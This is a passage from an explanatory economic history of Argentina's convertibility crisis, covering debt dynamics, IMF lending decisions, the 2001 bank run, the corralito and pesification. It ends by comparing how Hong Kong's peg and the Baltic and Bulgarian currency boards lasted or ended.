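3. Lenders who worried about the debt charged more interest, which widened the deficit and discouraged investment.
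4. Doubts about the debt became doubts about the peso, because a government that cannot borrow may start to print money. Interest rates rose again, and the recession deepened.

The formula that Calvo and colleagues use for the public debt shows how quickly the second and third steps can overwhelm a government. To keep the debt ratio constant, it needs a budget surplus before interest of

required surplus = debt ratio × [(1 + interest rate) ÷ (1 + growth rate) − 1]

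If a government's debt is 50 percent of output, real interest is 7.1 percent and growth is 3.8 percent, it needs a surplus before interest of 1.6 percent of output to keep the debt from growing relative to output. If growth stops, it needs 3.6 percent, and if the interest rate also rises to 10 percent, it needs 5 percent. Argentina's surplus before interest was 0.5 percent of output in 2000.

The new government tried to revive growth by restoring confidence. It raised taxes in January 2000, hoping that a smaller deficit would bring back foreign capital. Frenkel argues that convertibility had left the government so few tools that its measures mattered mainly as signals to investors. Higher taxes reassured investors but also reduced demand. The budget balance before interest improved in 2000, but output shrank again and the debt ratio rose by another three percentage points.

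The government also tried to lower costs by loosening employment law. But senators were accused of taking bribes to pass the reform, and in October 2000 Vice President Carlos Álvarez resigned in protest at the cabinet's inaction. By the end of that year, private lenders had effectively stopped lending to the government voluntarily. The IMF and other lenders put together a package advertised at about 40 billion dollars, though much of it had to come from official lenders other than the IMF and from private sources. The package calmed investors only briefly, and the government's measures from March 2001 frightened them further.

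Someone in Argentina had to bear the losses, whether through higher taxes, lower public wages or unpaid debts. Calvo and colleagues describe the struggle over who would bear them as a war of attrition, in which each group holds out, hoping another will give in first. Investors meanwhile postponed projects because ordinary profits could not make up for the risk that the government would take part of their capital. The delay reduced tax revenue and increased the eventual losses.

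### Why officials did not discourage dollar borrowing

A cautious bank regulator would have made it expensive to lend dollars to a bus company, for instance by requiring the bank to hold more capital against the loan. Argentina's authorities had reason not to, according to de la Torre and colleagues. If a peso was always going to be worth a dollar, a dollar loan was no riskier than a peso loan. Treating it as riskier would have signaled to depositors that the regulators thought the peso might be devalued.

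The finance ministry had the same problem with its own borrowing, and it borrowed in dollars. Peso bonds would have protected it against devaluation, but investors demanded higher interest on them. De la Torre and colleagues argue that if the government had paid this extra interest, investors would have thought it was buying insurance against the failure of its own promise.

This explanation is inferred from incentives, because de la Torre and colleagues cite no record of officials giving such reasons. Dollar debt was also cheaper, which may have been enough reason for a finance minister with a deficit to prefer it. But the history of the rule requiring more capital against high-interest loans supports their reading. Regulators at first used different scales for peso and dollar loans. Peso loans carried higher rates, so the rule may have encouraged banks to lend in dollars. In 1999, when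 fear of devaluation had become a policy concern, the authorities abolished the separate scales instead of using them to discourage dollar loans.

Banks matched dollar deposits with dollar loans, but this only moved the risk to borrowers with peso incomes. If those borrowers could not repay, the banks would not have the dollars they owed depositors, so each new dollar loan made leaving the peg more damaging. Frenkel thinks banks and depositors were both wrong to believe the matching protected them. De la Torre and colleagues regard dollar borrowing as essential to how convertibility worked, though its designers had not intended it. They think it also helps explain the swings in the currency premium. In calm periods, investors saw how much damage a devaluation would do and concluded that the government would avoid it. In a crisis, the same prospect gave them more reason to get out before anyone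 else.

Fear of sending the wrong signal also limited what people could discuss. After Brazil's devaluation, IMF staff began to think seriously about whether the peg could last and how Argentina might leave it. The evaluation office found that they did not raise this with the IMF's executive board. They did not raise it with the Argentine authorities either, out of deference to a country's right to choose its own regime. They worried that a leak would start a run on the peso, and their own analysis showed that leaving would already be very costly. De Beaufort Wijnholds later wrote that any exit plan should have called for abandoning the currency board when Brazil floated.

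Inside Argentina, the few critics of the regime risked being dismissed as "devaluationists". Frenkel attributes part of the silence on the subject to self-interest. Banks, foreign-owned companies and large firms with foreign debts all wanted the parity to last. As dollar loans spread, many ordinary borrowers wanted this too. But he also thinks much of the silence was due to fear. Most people associated the fixed rate with stable prices, and any government that ended it would have been blamed for the disruption.

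### Budget, exchange rate or foreign capital?

Michael Mussa, the IMF's director of research until 2001, put most of the blame on the budget. De Beaufort Wijnholds quotes him as citing the "chronic inability of the Argentine authorities to run a responsible fiscal policy". Budget problems were already visible during the boom, before foreign lenders left, which supports his view. Public debt rose from 28.3 percent of output in 1992 to 37.7 percent in 1997, even though the economy was growing fast and the government was selling state companies. Argentina missed the yearly deficit targets in its IMF programmes from 1994 onwards, and the IMF repeatedly granted waivers. Between 1993 and 1999 the government also took on old liabilities outside the budget that averaged more than 2 percent of output a year, including pension arrears that courts ordered it to pay.

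Federal politics made it harder to restrain spending. Voters credited provincial politicians for spending money that the federal government had to raise, and President Menem's attempt to win a third term set off a spending contest within his party. Argentina's tax revenue was about 18 percent of output, compared with around 30 percent in Brazil.

The later deficits fit Mussa's account less well. From 1998 to 2001 they total about 16 percent of a year's output, and all but 1.2 points of that is interest. Interest depends partly on earlier borrowing and partly on the rates that frightened lenders charge. Argentina's finances also did not look unusually bad by regional standards. In 1998 Colombia ran a deficit before interest of 3 percent of output, and Brazil had a larger debt, yet neither suffered a comparable collapse. A defender of the fiscal explanation can rightly answer that a government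 unable to print money needs healthier finances than one that can, but this makes the peg part of the cause.

Frenkel blames the exchange rate regime directly. The expensive peso produced a trade deficit whenever the economy grew, and payments to foreign lenders and investors added to the external deficit each year. Argentina therefore needed ever larger capital inflows to keep growing. If the regime was at fault, Argentina should have fared worse than a country with a floating currency that lenders considered about as risky. In 1999 investors demanded about the same risk premium from Argentina as from Brazil, whose currency floated, and Argentina had one of the deepest recessions in the region.

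The evaluation office blames the long slump on wages that did not fall easily, but Frenkel found that Argentine wages responded to unemployment about as much as American wages did, while prices barely fell in response. Consumer prices fell by only about 4 percent between the end of 1998 and the end of 2001. At that pace, if foreign prices had risen by 2 percent a year, Argentine goods would have taken about twelve years to become a third cheaper relative to foreign ones.

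But the exchange rate alone cannot explain the timing. Argentine goods were about as expensive at the end of 1993 as at the end of 1999, yet the economy grew by 5.8 percent in 1994. Exports fell by 10.5 percent in 1999, but they made up 9 percent of output, so the direct loss was only about 1 percent of output. Exports then grew by 11.6 percent in 2000, but the recession continued. Floating did not guarantee a better result either. When Ecuador let its currency float in 1999 with large dollar debts, devaluation bankrupted borrowers, and the bankruptcies drove the currency down further.

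Calvo and colleagues treated the halt in foreign lending as the primary cause. They did not think Argentina's yearly deficits were unreasonably large for a country with a fixed exchange rate. By their account, the damage should be worst in countries that export little and owe dollars. The timing of the recession fits their explanation, since it began just after Russia's default and before Brazil's devaluation. Ecuador fits too. Its currency mismatch was as severe as Argentina's and it also had a financial collapse, although comparing five countries is a weak test.

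Foreign money did not dry up at once, since in 1999 Argentina ran an external deficit of 4.2 percent of output and still added 1.5 billion dollars to its reserves without drawing on the IMF. Perry and Servén (2003), in *The anatomy of a multiple crisis*, concluded that global shocks hit Argentina no harder than other emerging markets in the last years of convertibility. De la Torre and colleagues also cite Perry and Servén's finding that the capital flight of 2000 and 2001 came mainly from domestic causes. Calvo and colleagues could reply to this evidence that their explanation needs only an ordinary shock and an unusually fragile country. But much of that fragility came from dollar debts that convertibility had encouraged. Calvo and colleagues also accept that the peg did harm by hiding the state of the public finances, since the debt looked moderate at one peso to the dollar and politicians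 saw little reason for painful cuts.

Perry and Servén argue that Argentina's hard peg, weak budget and mismatched debts were individually no more dangerous than similar weaknesses elsewhere in the region, but together left it more exposed than any of its neighbours. This explains why Brazil could survive with more debt and Colombia with a larger deficit before interest. The argument is hard to test, however, because any combination of weaknesses found only in Argentina would fit a single collapse.

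The evaluation office comes closest to combining the fiscal and exchange rate explanations, tracing Argentina's vulnerability to the conflict between loose budgets and convertibility and treating the external shocks as triggers. If the government had run surpluses in the 1990s, it could have borrowed through the recession instead of raising taxes during it, but firms and households that earned pesos would still have owed dollars. Korea's government rescued private debtors in 1997, which added more than 30 percent of output to the public debt. Calvo and colleagues calculated that if Argentina had taken over its companies' debts in the same way, it would have needed a permanent budget surplus before interest of more than 3 percent of output. Without that surplus, creditors would have had to write off about three quarters of what they were owed.

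## How did convertibility break in 2001 and 2002?

Argentina had three economy ministers in March 2001. José Luis Machinea resigned early in the month, when the federal deficit was heading for 10 billion dollars instead of the 6.5 billion agreed with the IMF. His successor, Ricardo López Murphy, proposed a budget adjustment worth about 1 percent of output, mostly through spending cuts. Strong political opposition to the plan forced him to resign two weeks after taking office. Depositors began to withdraw money faster. De la Rúa then brought back Domingo Cavallo, who had introduced convertibility ten years earlier, and Congress gave him special powers to legislate by decree. Cavallo promised to keep the parity, but over the next nine months he and the government weakened most of the rules that supported it.

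### Loosening the rule

On 16 April Cavallo asked Congress to tie the peso to a basket made up half of dollars and half of euros. The change would take effect once a euro was worth one dollar, so the switch would not alter the peso's value. After that, if the dollar rose by 10 percent against the euro, the peso would rise by only about 5 percent. This addressed a real weakness of the dollar peg, since Argentina traded mostly with countries other than the United States. Congress approved the plan in mid-June, but the euro was still worth less than a dollar, and de Beaufort Wijnholds recalls that the dollar's further rise made people expect a devaluation.

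In mid-June, before the euro had recovered, Cavallo introduced a "convergence factor" to help exporters. It paid them a subsidy and charged importers a duty, as if the basket were already in force. If a euro was worth 86 US cents, half a dollar plus half a euro came to 93 cents, so an exporter who earned 100 dollars received 107.5 pesos, and an importer paid 107.5 pesos for goods priced at 100 dollars. Savers still exchanged pesos for dollars one for one. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office notes that this was in effect a devaluation for trade in everything except energy. IMF staff decided that the scheme did not break the fund's rules against multiple exchange rates, because the subsidy passed through the budget. Investors concluded that the government no longer thought the parity was workable.

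Cavallo also pushed out the central bank's president, Pedro Pou, whom investors regarded as a strict guardian of sound money. Pou resigned on 25 April, and in the same month Cavallo used his special powers to change the bank's charter. Until then, Argentine government bonds could make up no more than a third of the reserves behind the peso. Under the new charter, bonds that the central bank took from commercial banks in exchange for loans no longer counted towards that limit, so it could create pesos without limit to lend against government bonds.

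According to de la Torre and colleagues, the central bank never used this freedom in 2001 to go beyond the old limit. The change did harm because it made people doubt that the limit would hold. Cavallo's 2001 cut in banks' reserve requirements also added to existing doubts about whether the authorities would stand by the currency board, although a similar cut in 1995 had not worsened withdrawals.

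The currency premium rose steeply after April. Cavallo's measures do not fully explain the rise, because the deficit was growing and credit rating agencies were downgrading the government's debt at the same time. De la Torre and colleagues find it hard to say whether his gamble was unreasonable when he made it, since leaving the peg early would also have been very costly.

### Running out of lenders

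The government still had to pay its bills, and foreign private lenders had largely stopped lending to it. In April it pressed banks in Argentina to buy 2 billion dollars of its bonds and let them count the bonds towards up to 18 percent of their required liquid reserves. Banks that used the bonds this way replaced money they could pay out during a run with claims on a government that might default. Claims on the government rose from less than 10 percent of the banking system's assets in 1994 to 15 percent at the end of 2000 and more than 20 percent at the end of 2001.

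In June the government postponed payments on part of its debt in what became known as the mega-swap. Holders exchanged 52 old bonds, with a face value of about 30 billion dollars, for five new ones that fell due later. The new bonds paid almost 10 percentage points more than US government bonds. De Beaufort Wijnholds quotes Michael Mussa's estimate that the swap reduced payments by 12 billion dollars between 2001 and 2005 and added 66 billion to payments after 2005.

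Comparing the two sums directly makes the swap look worse than it was, because a dollar due in fifteen years is less of a burden than a dollar due now. But a debt of 12 billion dollars left unpaid for twelve years at 15 percent interest grows to about 64 billion, so Mussa's figures roughly match borrowing at that rate. Argentina could not have paid that rate for long while its economy was shrinking. The swap also weakened the banks' defences, because it reduced the stock of Argentine bonds that qualified under the central bank's arrangement to sell bonds to a group of foreign banks for cash in an emergency.

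On 10 July the government had to pay about 14 percentage points more than the United States to sell a short-term bond. It then adopted a "zero deficit" law, which required equal percentage cuts in all spending other than interest whenever a deficit was expected. The government cut federal wages and contracts by 13 percent but could not extend the cut to provincial employees. It never made the further cuts the law required, because it judged them politically impossible.

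### Quasi-money

Governments that could neither borrow enough nor cut enough began to pay people with paper of their own. The federal government issued the lecop, a small-denomination bond that holders could use to pay federal taxes. The province of Buenos Aires issued the patacón, and other provinces followed with the quebracho, the bocade and the cecacor. De la Torre and colleagues give the amounts in circulation:

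| Million pesos | December 2001 | March 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Lecop | 1,039 | 2,543 |
| Patacón (Buenos Aires province) | 822 | 1,591 |
| Other provincial paper | 805 | 1,000 |
| Total | 2,666 | 5,134 |
| As a share of pesos in circulation | 26.2% | 37.5% |

The convertibility law required the central bank to back its pesos, but treasuries issued these notes without dollar backing. A province that owed a teacher 500 pesos could print patacones and pay her with them. She could spend them at a shop, and the shopkeeper could use them to pay tax. Because the issuers accepted most of the notes at face value for taxes, they never traded more than 10 percent below the peso. Private employers also paid wages in them, which lowered their labour costs slightly.

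Quasi-money kept public services running, and tax offices accepted part of it back as tax payments. But a province could not use its own notes to pay foreign creditors. The notes also reminded Argentines daily that their governments had run out of pesos.

### Which depositors ran

Some Argentines blamed the bank run on a few weak banks that had lent too much to the government. De la Torre and colleagues tested this with monthly data on the 50 largest banks, which held 98 percent of private deposits in December 2000. They separated peso accounts from dollar accounts, and time deposits from accounts that customers could draw on at will.

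By November 2001, 47 of the 50 banks had lost deposits. Local private banks lost 20 percent on average, foreign banks 19 percent and public banks 17 percent. Depositors therefore did not move as a group to foreign banks, even though many people had expected those banks' head offices to stand behind them. The currency of the account made a much larger difference:

| Average change per bank, December 2000 to November 2001 | Peso accounts | Dollar accounts |
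|---|---|---|
| Demand and savings deposits | −34% | +25% |
| Time deposits | −40% | −5% |

Between February and the middle of 2001, many depositors moved pesos into dollar accounts at the same bank. This is the strongest evidence that the run began with fear for the peso, since people who feared only that a bank would fail would have withdrawn both pesos and dollars. Depositors later withdrew dollars as well. De la Torre and colleagues think that by then people expected a devaluation to bankrupt the banks or lead the government to seize deposits.

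Statistical tests support this. Between 1997 and 1999, banks with more capital and fewer bad loans attracted more deposits, but in 2000 and 2001 those differences had no detectable effect. Individual banks' characteristics accounted for 19 percent of the explained variation in peso deposits in the earlier period and 4 percent in the later one. Peso withdrawals instead rose with the currency premium, even after allowing for fear of a government default. Withdrawals of dollar time deposits followed the risk of default more closely. Banks that held more government debt did not lose deposits faster than others when that risk rose.

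Even the full model explained no more than 15 percent of the monthly changes at individual banks. The correlation also does not prove that fear of devaluation came first, because withdrawals can themselves raise the premium as people sell pesos and push up peso interest rates. However, the early movement from peso to dollar accounts is separate evidence that the fear did come first.

### Four decisions at the IMF

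The IMF's executive board financed convertibility until December 2001. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office records the board's decisions and the growth each programme assumed for 2001. Argentina's economy shrank by 4.4 percent that year.

| Date in 2001 | Decision | Growth assumed for 2001 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Enlarges the existing loan to about 14 billion dollars | 2.5% |
| 21 May | Pays out 1.2 billion despite missed targets | 2.0% |
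| 7 September | Adds 8 billion, of which 5 billion at once | −1.4% |
| 5 December | Withholds 1.3 billion | |

In January 2001 the IMF's board hoped that its loans would bring private lenders back. Argentina had not drawn on IMF loans for three years, and it had recovered well after 1995. The IMF's evaluation office considers the decision to lend defensible as a gamble, but criticizes the IMF for having no plan in case it failed. The programme needed private lenders to return by about the end of March, but the board never defined what would count as failure to meet this condition.

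Argentina's federal deficit for the first quarter of 2001 was 3.1 billion dollars, above the limit of 2.1 billion, and by May lenders were again demanding crisis-level interest rates. In late April, an internal IMF task force had told management that avoiding a full-blown crisis "seems unlikely, though not impossible". The report to the board was milder. The directors voted unanimously to continue supporting Argentina, and one of them, from a large member country, explained that nobody had proposed a less costly strategy.

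About a week before the IMF decided to lend Argentina another 8 billion dollars, its managing director asked selected senior staff how likely the programme was to succeed. The most optimistic said 20 to 30 percent. Most of those present opposed lending more because they expected capital flight to drain the money and leave Argentina owing the IMF more. Supporters answered that four or five more months might help, and that if the policy then failed, the Argentine government would be responsible for the decision to end it. According to some participants, management feared a backlash in Latin America if the IMF abandoned a country that had followed its programmes for a decade.

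De Beaufort Wijnholds and the Swiss director abstained, which is rare on a board that normally decides by consensus. De Beaufort Wijnholds pointed out at the time that the programme projected a budget surplus before interest of 6 percent of output, although Argentina had not managed more than 1.5 percent in any of the previous ten years. He also doubted that spending cuts on that scale made sense in a deep recession, or that a country on the brink of default could soon borrow from private lenders again. But the board had no worked-out alternative, so its members could either approve a programme that would probably fail or refuse it and expect an immediate collapse.

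The IMF's management had agreed with Cavallo that he would discuss other policies if reserves fell below a threshold set just above what Argentina owed the IMF. The directors did not know this when they voted. The loans let the government postpone a decision, while every depositor who left in those months still received a full dollar for each peso. Reserves fell from 26 billion dollars in 1999 to 14 billion by the end of 2001, even with the IMF's money.

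### The corralito

In the last days of November, depositors withdrew more than 3.6 billion dollars in three days. By then banks had lost about 15 billion dollars since the start of the year, a fifth of their deposits. On 1 December the government limited cash withdrawals to 250 pesos or dollars a week per account and restricted transfers abroad. Argentines called this the corralito, or little fence, because people could still move money between accounts and pay by card but could take little of it out of the banking system.

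Pesos were still legally convertible into dollars at one to one, but the corralito kept depositors from withdrawing the pesos they would have needed to exchange. This protected the central bank's reserves and made a peso in a bank account less useful than a peso in cash. Cards and transfers did little for people who were paid in cash or bought from shops that accepted only cash.

The liquid reserves built up after 1995 had seemed large enough to withstand a bigger run. But the government had absorbed some of this liquidity, and the rest was unevenly spread. In late 2001 officials pressed banks with plenty of cash to lend to those short of it, mostly public banks. De la Torre and colleagues describe the corralito as an extreme and very inefficient way of sharing the burden between the two groups. In a memorandum written that summer, IMF staff had predicted a default, the end of the peg, damage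 to the banks and political upheaval, and had advised the authorities not to freeze deposits.

On 5 December the IMF announced it would not release the next instalment of its loan, because the government was set to miss its deficit target for the year by 2.6 billion dollars. Cavallo had just said the talks were going well. On 13 December he completed an exchange in which mainly domestic creditors swapped about 42 billion dollars of federal bonds for loans with lower interest and later repayment. A second exchange, for foreign creditors, never took place.

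By then, crowds were demonstrating against the corralito and the government's other economic policies. Riots spread, and de la Rúa declared a state of emergency on 19 December. Cavallo resigned, and de la Rúa followed on 20 December. The violence killed 39 people across the country, five of them around the Plaza de Mayo, the square in front of the presidential palace. On 23 December an interim president, Adolfo Rodríguez Saá, suspended payments on part of the government's debt, and within days he too resigned.

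Congress then chose Eduardo Duhalde, a Peronist, who ended convertibility in the first week of January 2002. His government set a rate of 1.40 pesos to the dollar for foreign trade and let the market decide the rate for other transactions. The official rate proved too low almost immediately, and in February the government let the peso float.

### Pesification

Most bank loans and deposits were still in dollars. To spare borrowers with peso incomes, the government forcibly converted both into pesos, at one peso per dollar for loans and 1.40 for deposits. It also postponed the repayment of time deposits, a measure people called the corralón, or large fence.

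The table shows how this affected a dollar loan and two kinds of deposit, each worth 100 dollars before the change. It uses the exchange rate at the end of 2002, about 3.4 pesos to the dollar, and leaves out later adjustments for inflation.

| | Amount after conversion | Value in dollars at the end of 2002 |
|---|---|---|
| Borrower who owed 100 dollars | Owes 100 pesos | 29 |
| Depositor who had 100 dollars | Has 140 pesos | 41 |
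| Depositor who had 100 pesos | Has 100 pesos | 29 |
| Bank with 100 dollars of loans and of deposits | Is short by 40 pesos | −12 |

Borrowers were better off than if they had still owed dollars, but some gained more than others. A household with a peso wage and a mortgage mostly avoided a loss. An exporter or a company with money abroad still had dollars, and could repay its loan with less than a third as many as before.

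Depositors who had saved in dollars to protect themselves from the peso lost more than half of their savings' dollar value. The government linked converted deposits to consumer prices, which rose by about 41 percent in 2002. With a full year's adjustment, the 140 pesos would have grown to about 197, or 58 dollars. The government at first linked loans to the same index but later exempted some, which shifted more of the cost to the banks.

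The government promised to compensate the banks with bonds worth an estimated 14.6 billion pesos. Most of these bonds, the equivalent of 9.8 billion dollars, had to be in dollars because the banks also had foreign debts that Argentina could not convert into pesos by decree. De la Torre and colleagues point out that the government making this promise was itself bankrupt.

They also think that pesification made the currency's fall worse. It turned dollar savings into pesos when nobody wanted to save in pesos, so savers tried to buy dollars as soon as they could get at their money, which pushed the price of a dollar up further. The government decided on pesification without consulting the IMF, which did not agree on a new programme with Argentina for another year.

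### The economic toll

Output fell by 10.9 percent in 2002, which left it about 18 percent below its 1998 level. Unemployment reached 21.5 percent in May 2002. In the cities covered by the official household survey, the poverty rate rose from 38.3 percent in October 2001 to 57.5 percent a year later. Prices had risen much faster than wages, so many people fell below the poverty line without losing their jobs.

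It is hard to say how much of this the exit caused. The economy had been shrinking for more than three years, and a country cut off from foreign loans would have had to spend less in any case. But the bank freeze, the default and the rewriting of contracts all came within about two months, and together they stopped most lending. De la Torre and colleagues wrote that Argentina had gained a flexible currency but lost a working banking system.

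Hyperinflation did not return. People went on using pesos for everyday payments, and after the corralito ended in December 2002, the amount they held in cash and current accounts remained slightly above its earlier level relative to output. They had, however, lost confidence in the peso as a place to keep savings.

### The law that made deposits untouchable

Congress tried to rule out a seizure of deposits in August 2001, only months before one happened. Law 25.466 declared all bank deposits *intangibles*, or untouchable. The state could not exchange them for government bonds, delay their repayment, or change their interest rate or currency. The law also described depositors' claims as acquired rights, protected as property under the constitution.

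The government imposed the corralito by decree about three months later. In January 2002, the emergency law that ended the parity also suspended Law 25.466, and a decree of 3 February converted the deposits. Congress could set the promise aside with the same kind of vote that had created it. It had similarly overridden existing contracts when it passed the convertibility law in 1991.

Depositors sued, many of them using the *amparo*, a fast procedure for protecting constitutional rights. Judges ordered banks to pay in many cases. On 1 February 2002, in the Smith case, the Supreme Court held the limits on withdrawals unconstitutional. Two days later, the government tried to suspend such lawsuits for 180 days by decree.

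The court changed its position more than once:

- In March 2003 it ruled against pesification in a case brought by the province of San Luis, which had dollar deposits in a state-owned bank.
- In October 2004, after several judges had been replaced, it upheld pesification in the Bustos case.
- In December 2006, in the Massa case, it awarded a saver 1.40 pesos per dollar, adjusted for inflation, plus 4 percent interest a year.

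By then a dollar cost only about three pesos, so the Massa formula gave savers, who had waited five years, roughly the market value of their original dollars. The court also had to consider who would cover the banks' losses. De la Torre and colleagues had warned in January 2003 that if judges turned deposits back into dollars but left loans in pesos, the government would probably have to cover those losses with taxpayers' money.

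Foreign investors could also bring claims before tribunals outside Argentina under investment treaties. Many of them owned shares in utilities whose dollar charges the emergency law had converted into pesos and frozen. In 2005 a tribunal awarded 133 million dollars to CMS, an American company with a stake in a gas pipeline operator, and rejected Argentina's defence that the crisis had left it no choice. A year later, in a similar case brought by the American energy company LG&E, another tribunal accepted that defence for part of the period. LG&E eventually won 57 million dollars. In 2010 review committees annulled awards to two more American companies, Enron and Sempra. Argentina left several other awards unpaid for years. In 2013 it settled five of them with bonds, and the holders accepted less than the tribunals had granted.

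## Why have other hard pegs lasted or ended without a collapse?

Hong Kong has kept its currency board since 1983, through several attacks and a long deflation. Estonia, Lithuania and Bulgaria ended theirs by joining the euro, which preserved the value of every deposit and debt. Ecuador has used the dollar since 2000, while Zimbabwe adopted it in 2009 and tried to end its use in 2019. Five factors help explain why these countries fared differently from Argentina: the size of their reserves, their public debt, how easily their wages and prices fall, how much they trade with the issuer of their anchor currency, and whether they had planned an exit.

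### Hong Kong and the attack of 1998

The Hong Kong dollar had floated since 1974. In September 1983, while Britain and China were negotiating over the territory's future, the currency fell to about 9.6 per US dollar, and on 17 October the government fixed it at 7.80. The Basic Law, Hong Kong's constitution since 1997, requires full reserves behind the currency but doesn't specify an exchange rate. The government could change the rate without a vote in the legislature, so the peg is legally a weaker commitment than Argentina's law of 1991.

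A speculator who expects a devaluation borrows Hong Kong dollars, sells them for US dollars and hopes to buy them back for less. The board defends the peg by making the borrowing expensive. In October 1997 heavy selling drained the balances that banks held with the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), normally only HK$2 to 3 billion, and the overnight interest rate briefly reached almost 300 percent a year. The selling then eased. Norman Chan, who ran the authority's operations in 1998, gives these figures in the HKMA's *Asian Financial Crisis* (2019).

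In August 1998 the speculators were better prepared. Chan believed they had borrowed about HK$30 billion during the quiet months, so a jump in interest rates would do them little harm. They had also bet on a fall in share prices, which high interest rates tend to cause. At the end of July, 98,000 futures contracts on the Hang Seng share index were open, each worth HK$50 per index point. A fall of 1,000 points would have earned the sellers of those contracts HK$4.9 billion. By comparison, borrowing HK$30 billion at 10 percent a year costs about HK$8 million a day. Not every seller was attacking the currency, but those who were could now profit from the rise in interest rates that automatically defended the peg.

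On 14 August the authority began to buy shares and futures for the Exchange Fund, the government's reserve fund, which had never invested directly in shares. In two weeks it spent HK$118 billion, or 18 percent of the fund, according to the South China Morning Post. The index finished 18 percent higher than it started. By August 2000 the authority had recovered HK$72.5 billion of the money and still held about HK$175 billion at market value, according to HKMA's *The wicked month of August* (2000).

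In September 1998 the authority also adopted seven technical measures. It promised to buy Hong Kong dollars from banks at a stated rate, and it let banks borrow overnight more easily against the short-term paper it had issued. US dollars back this paper, so the loans give banks cash without creating unbacked money.

Like Argentina in 1995, Hong Kong had departed from the textbook rules to save its peg. It could do so because the government had large savings and almost no debt. It was also lucky that Russia defaulted on 17 August, because the banks that had lent to hedge funds then withdrew their credit, which forced the funds to close their positions in Asia. The default that helped Hong Kong also cut Argentina off from its lenders. Chan was defending his own decisions when he wrote, and it is impossible to know how long the operation would have held without Russia's default.

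Hong Kong's economy still had to adjust. Output fell by 5.1 percent in 1998, according to *The Economy*, an official review of the year. Consumer prices then fell for 68 consecutive months, by about 14 percent in total. Rents dropped sharply, but official measures of pay barely moved until 2003, when unemployment reached 8.7 percent. Economists often credit the peg's survival to flexible wages and prices, but the evidence is better for prices than for wages. Deflation made Argentina's debt unmanageable, but it did not do so in Hong Kong because the government owed so little.

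### The band in 2025 and 2026

The Hong Kong dollar can now move between 7.75 and 7.85 per US dollar, and in 2025 it touched both limits within two months. Foreign and mainland money flowed into Hong Kong shares in the spring, pushing the currency up to 7.75 four times in early May. Each time, the authority sold Hong Kong dollars. HKMA's *Monetary Stability*, a chapter of its annual report, gives the results:

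| 2025 | Banks' balances with the authority (HK$ billion) | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| End of April | 44.6 | The currency rose to 7.75 |
| End of May | 173.4 | Overnight interest rates fell to nearly zero |
| End of August | 54.1 | Short-term interest rates moved back towards US rates |

Hong Kong dollars were so cheap to borrow that traders sold them for US dollars, which paid more interest. This pushed the currency down to 7.85 per US dollar, and the authority bought Hong Kong dollars 12 times between late June and mid-August. It did not need to announce a policy or convince anyone that it would defend the peg.

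The pressure in 2026 built up more slowly. The currency weakened from mid-June, and in October *Widening HKD-USD rate gap pushes HKD towards 7.8500 weak-side CU* (Leung, 2026) reported a recent range of 7.8460 to 7.8475. The Federal Reserve had raised American interest rates in September, and demand for Hong Kong shares had cooled. In mid-November the currency stood at 7.8448, and banks borrowed HK$7.7 billion from the authority in one day, the most since December 2019, according to etnet's *《港元利率》港元拆息普遍向上* (2026).

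Hong Kong has to accept American interest rates whether or not they suit its economy. The IMF's *People’s Republic of China—Hong Kong Special Administrative Region* (2026) projects that output will be 2.2 percent below the economy's potential this year. An independent central bank would probably want lower rates in that situation. IMF staff still consider the peg appropriate and credible.

Hong Kong's foreign reserves stood at 440.5 billion US dollars at the end of October, or about 36 percent of M3, a broad measure of money (陳, 2026, *香港十月底外匯儲備升至4405億美元*). Kopcke's much lower figure, 7 percent of M2 in the late 1990s, probably includes only the assets that back the monetary base. Argentina's central bank and commercial banks together had enough liquid assets to cover about 39 percent of deposits at the end of 2000, so the quantity of reserves can't fully explain why Hong Kong's peg survived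 and Argentina's did not. Argentina's government needed money and drew on the banks' share of those assets. Hong Kong's government has not needed to do this, although its fiscal reserves fell from 33.4 percent of output in 2021 to 19.7 percent in 2025.

Hong Kong also does about half of its goods trade with mainland China and relatively little with the United States. In *Inside the LERS*, Ng and Kim (2026) examined daily data from 2015 to 2025 and found that the gap between American and local interest rates was the factor most consistently associated with the currency's movements. They expect Hong Kong's financial conditions to follow the mainland's more closely as the two economies integrate, which would make American interest rates a worse fit.

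Hong Kong's government has announced no plan to leave the peg. John Greenwood, the peg's chief architect, still considers it the city's best option. In The Standard's *HK's yuan push would not undermine local dollar, peg, Greenwood says* (2026), he suggests that a narrower band of 7.79 to 7.81 might make the peg more stable, though he offers this as an academic point.

### Leaving a currency board by joining the euro

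Estonia set up its currency board in 1992 and Bulgaria in 1997, both with the German mark as anchor until the euro replaced it. Lithuania tied its currency, the litas, to the US dollar in 1994. As its trade shifted towards Western Europe, it announced a change of anchor well in advance, and in February 2002 it moved to the euro at that day's market rate, so nobody gained or lost from the conversion itself. Argentina tried to bring the euro into its own peg in 2001, in the middle of a crisis, and investors took this as a step towards devaluation.

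Estonia joined the euro in 2011 and Lithuania in 2015. Bulgaria followed on 1 January 2026 at 1.95583 leva per euro (European Central Bank press release, *Bulgaria introduces the euro*, 2026). Its currency board had used that rate since the euro began.

Because the exchange rate did not change, the exit preserved the value of existing contracts. A deposit of 100,000 leva became 51,129 euros, and so did a debt of 100,000 leva. A firm that had borrowed in euros still owes the same amount, whereas a devaluation would have increased its debt in leva. About 70 percent of Bulgaria's government debt was already in euros before the switch, which would have made a devaluation very expensive but made joining the euro easier. Falagiarda, Gartner and Osterloh (2025), in *Bulgaria adopts the euro*, expected the costs of the switch to be minor and largely one-off.

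None of the three countries had this exit when it set up its board, since none was yet a member of the European Union. It became part of the plan later, because countries that join the Union commit to adopting the euro once they meet conditions on inflation, interest rates, public finances and exchange rate stability. They also need the other members' approval. Lithuania applied in 2006 and failed because its inflation was 0.1 percentage points too high. Bulgaria waited 19 years after joining the Union. Both had to keep their boards running in the meantime, including through the financial crisis of 2008.

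### What staying cost in 2008 to 2010

In 2007 the three countries depended more on foreign capital than Argentina ever had under convertibility. External deficits were around 15 percent of output in Estonia and Lithuania and more than 20 percent in Bulgaria. Much of the money financed house purchases and consumption, often through loans in euros. When the inflows stopped in 2008, many economists expected devaluations.

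Estonia and Lithuania kept their exchange rates and accepted deep recessions. Output fell by nearly 15 percent in both countries in 2009. Estonia's economy had already been shrinking in 2008, and its total loss was close to a fifth of output, about as much as Argentina lost between 1998 and 2002. By 2010 unemployment had roughly tripled, to about 17 percent in Estonia and 18 percent in Lithuania, and many working-age people emigrated.

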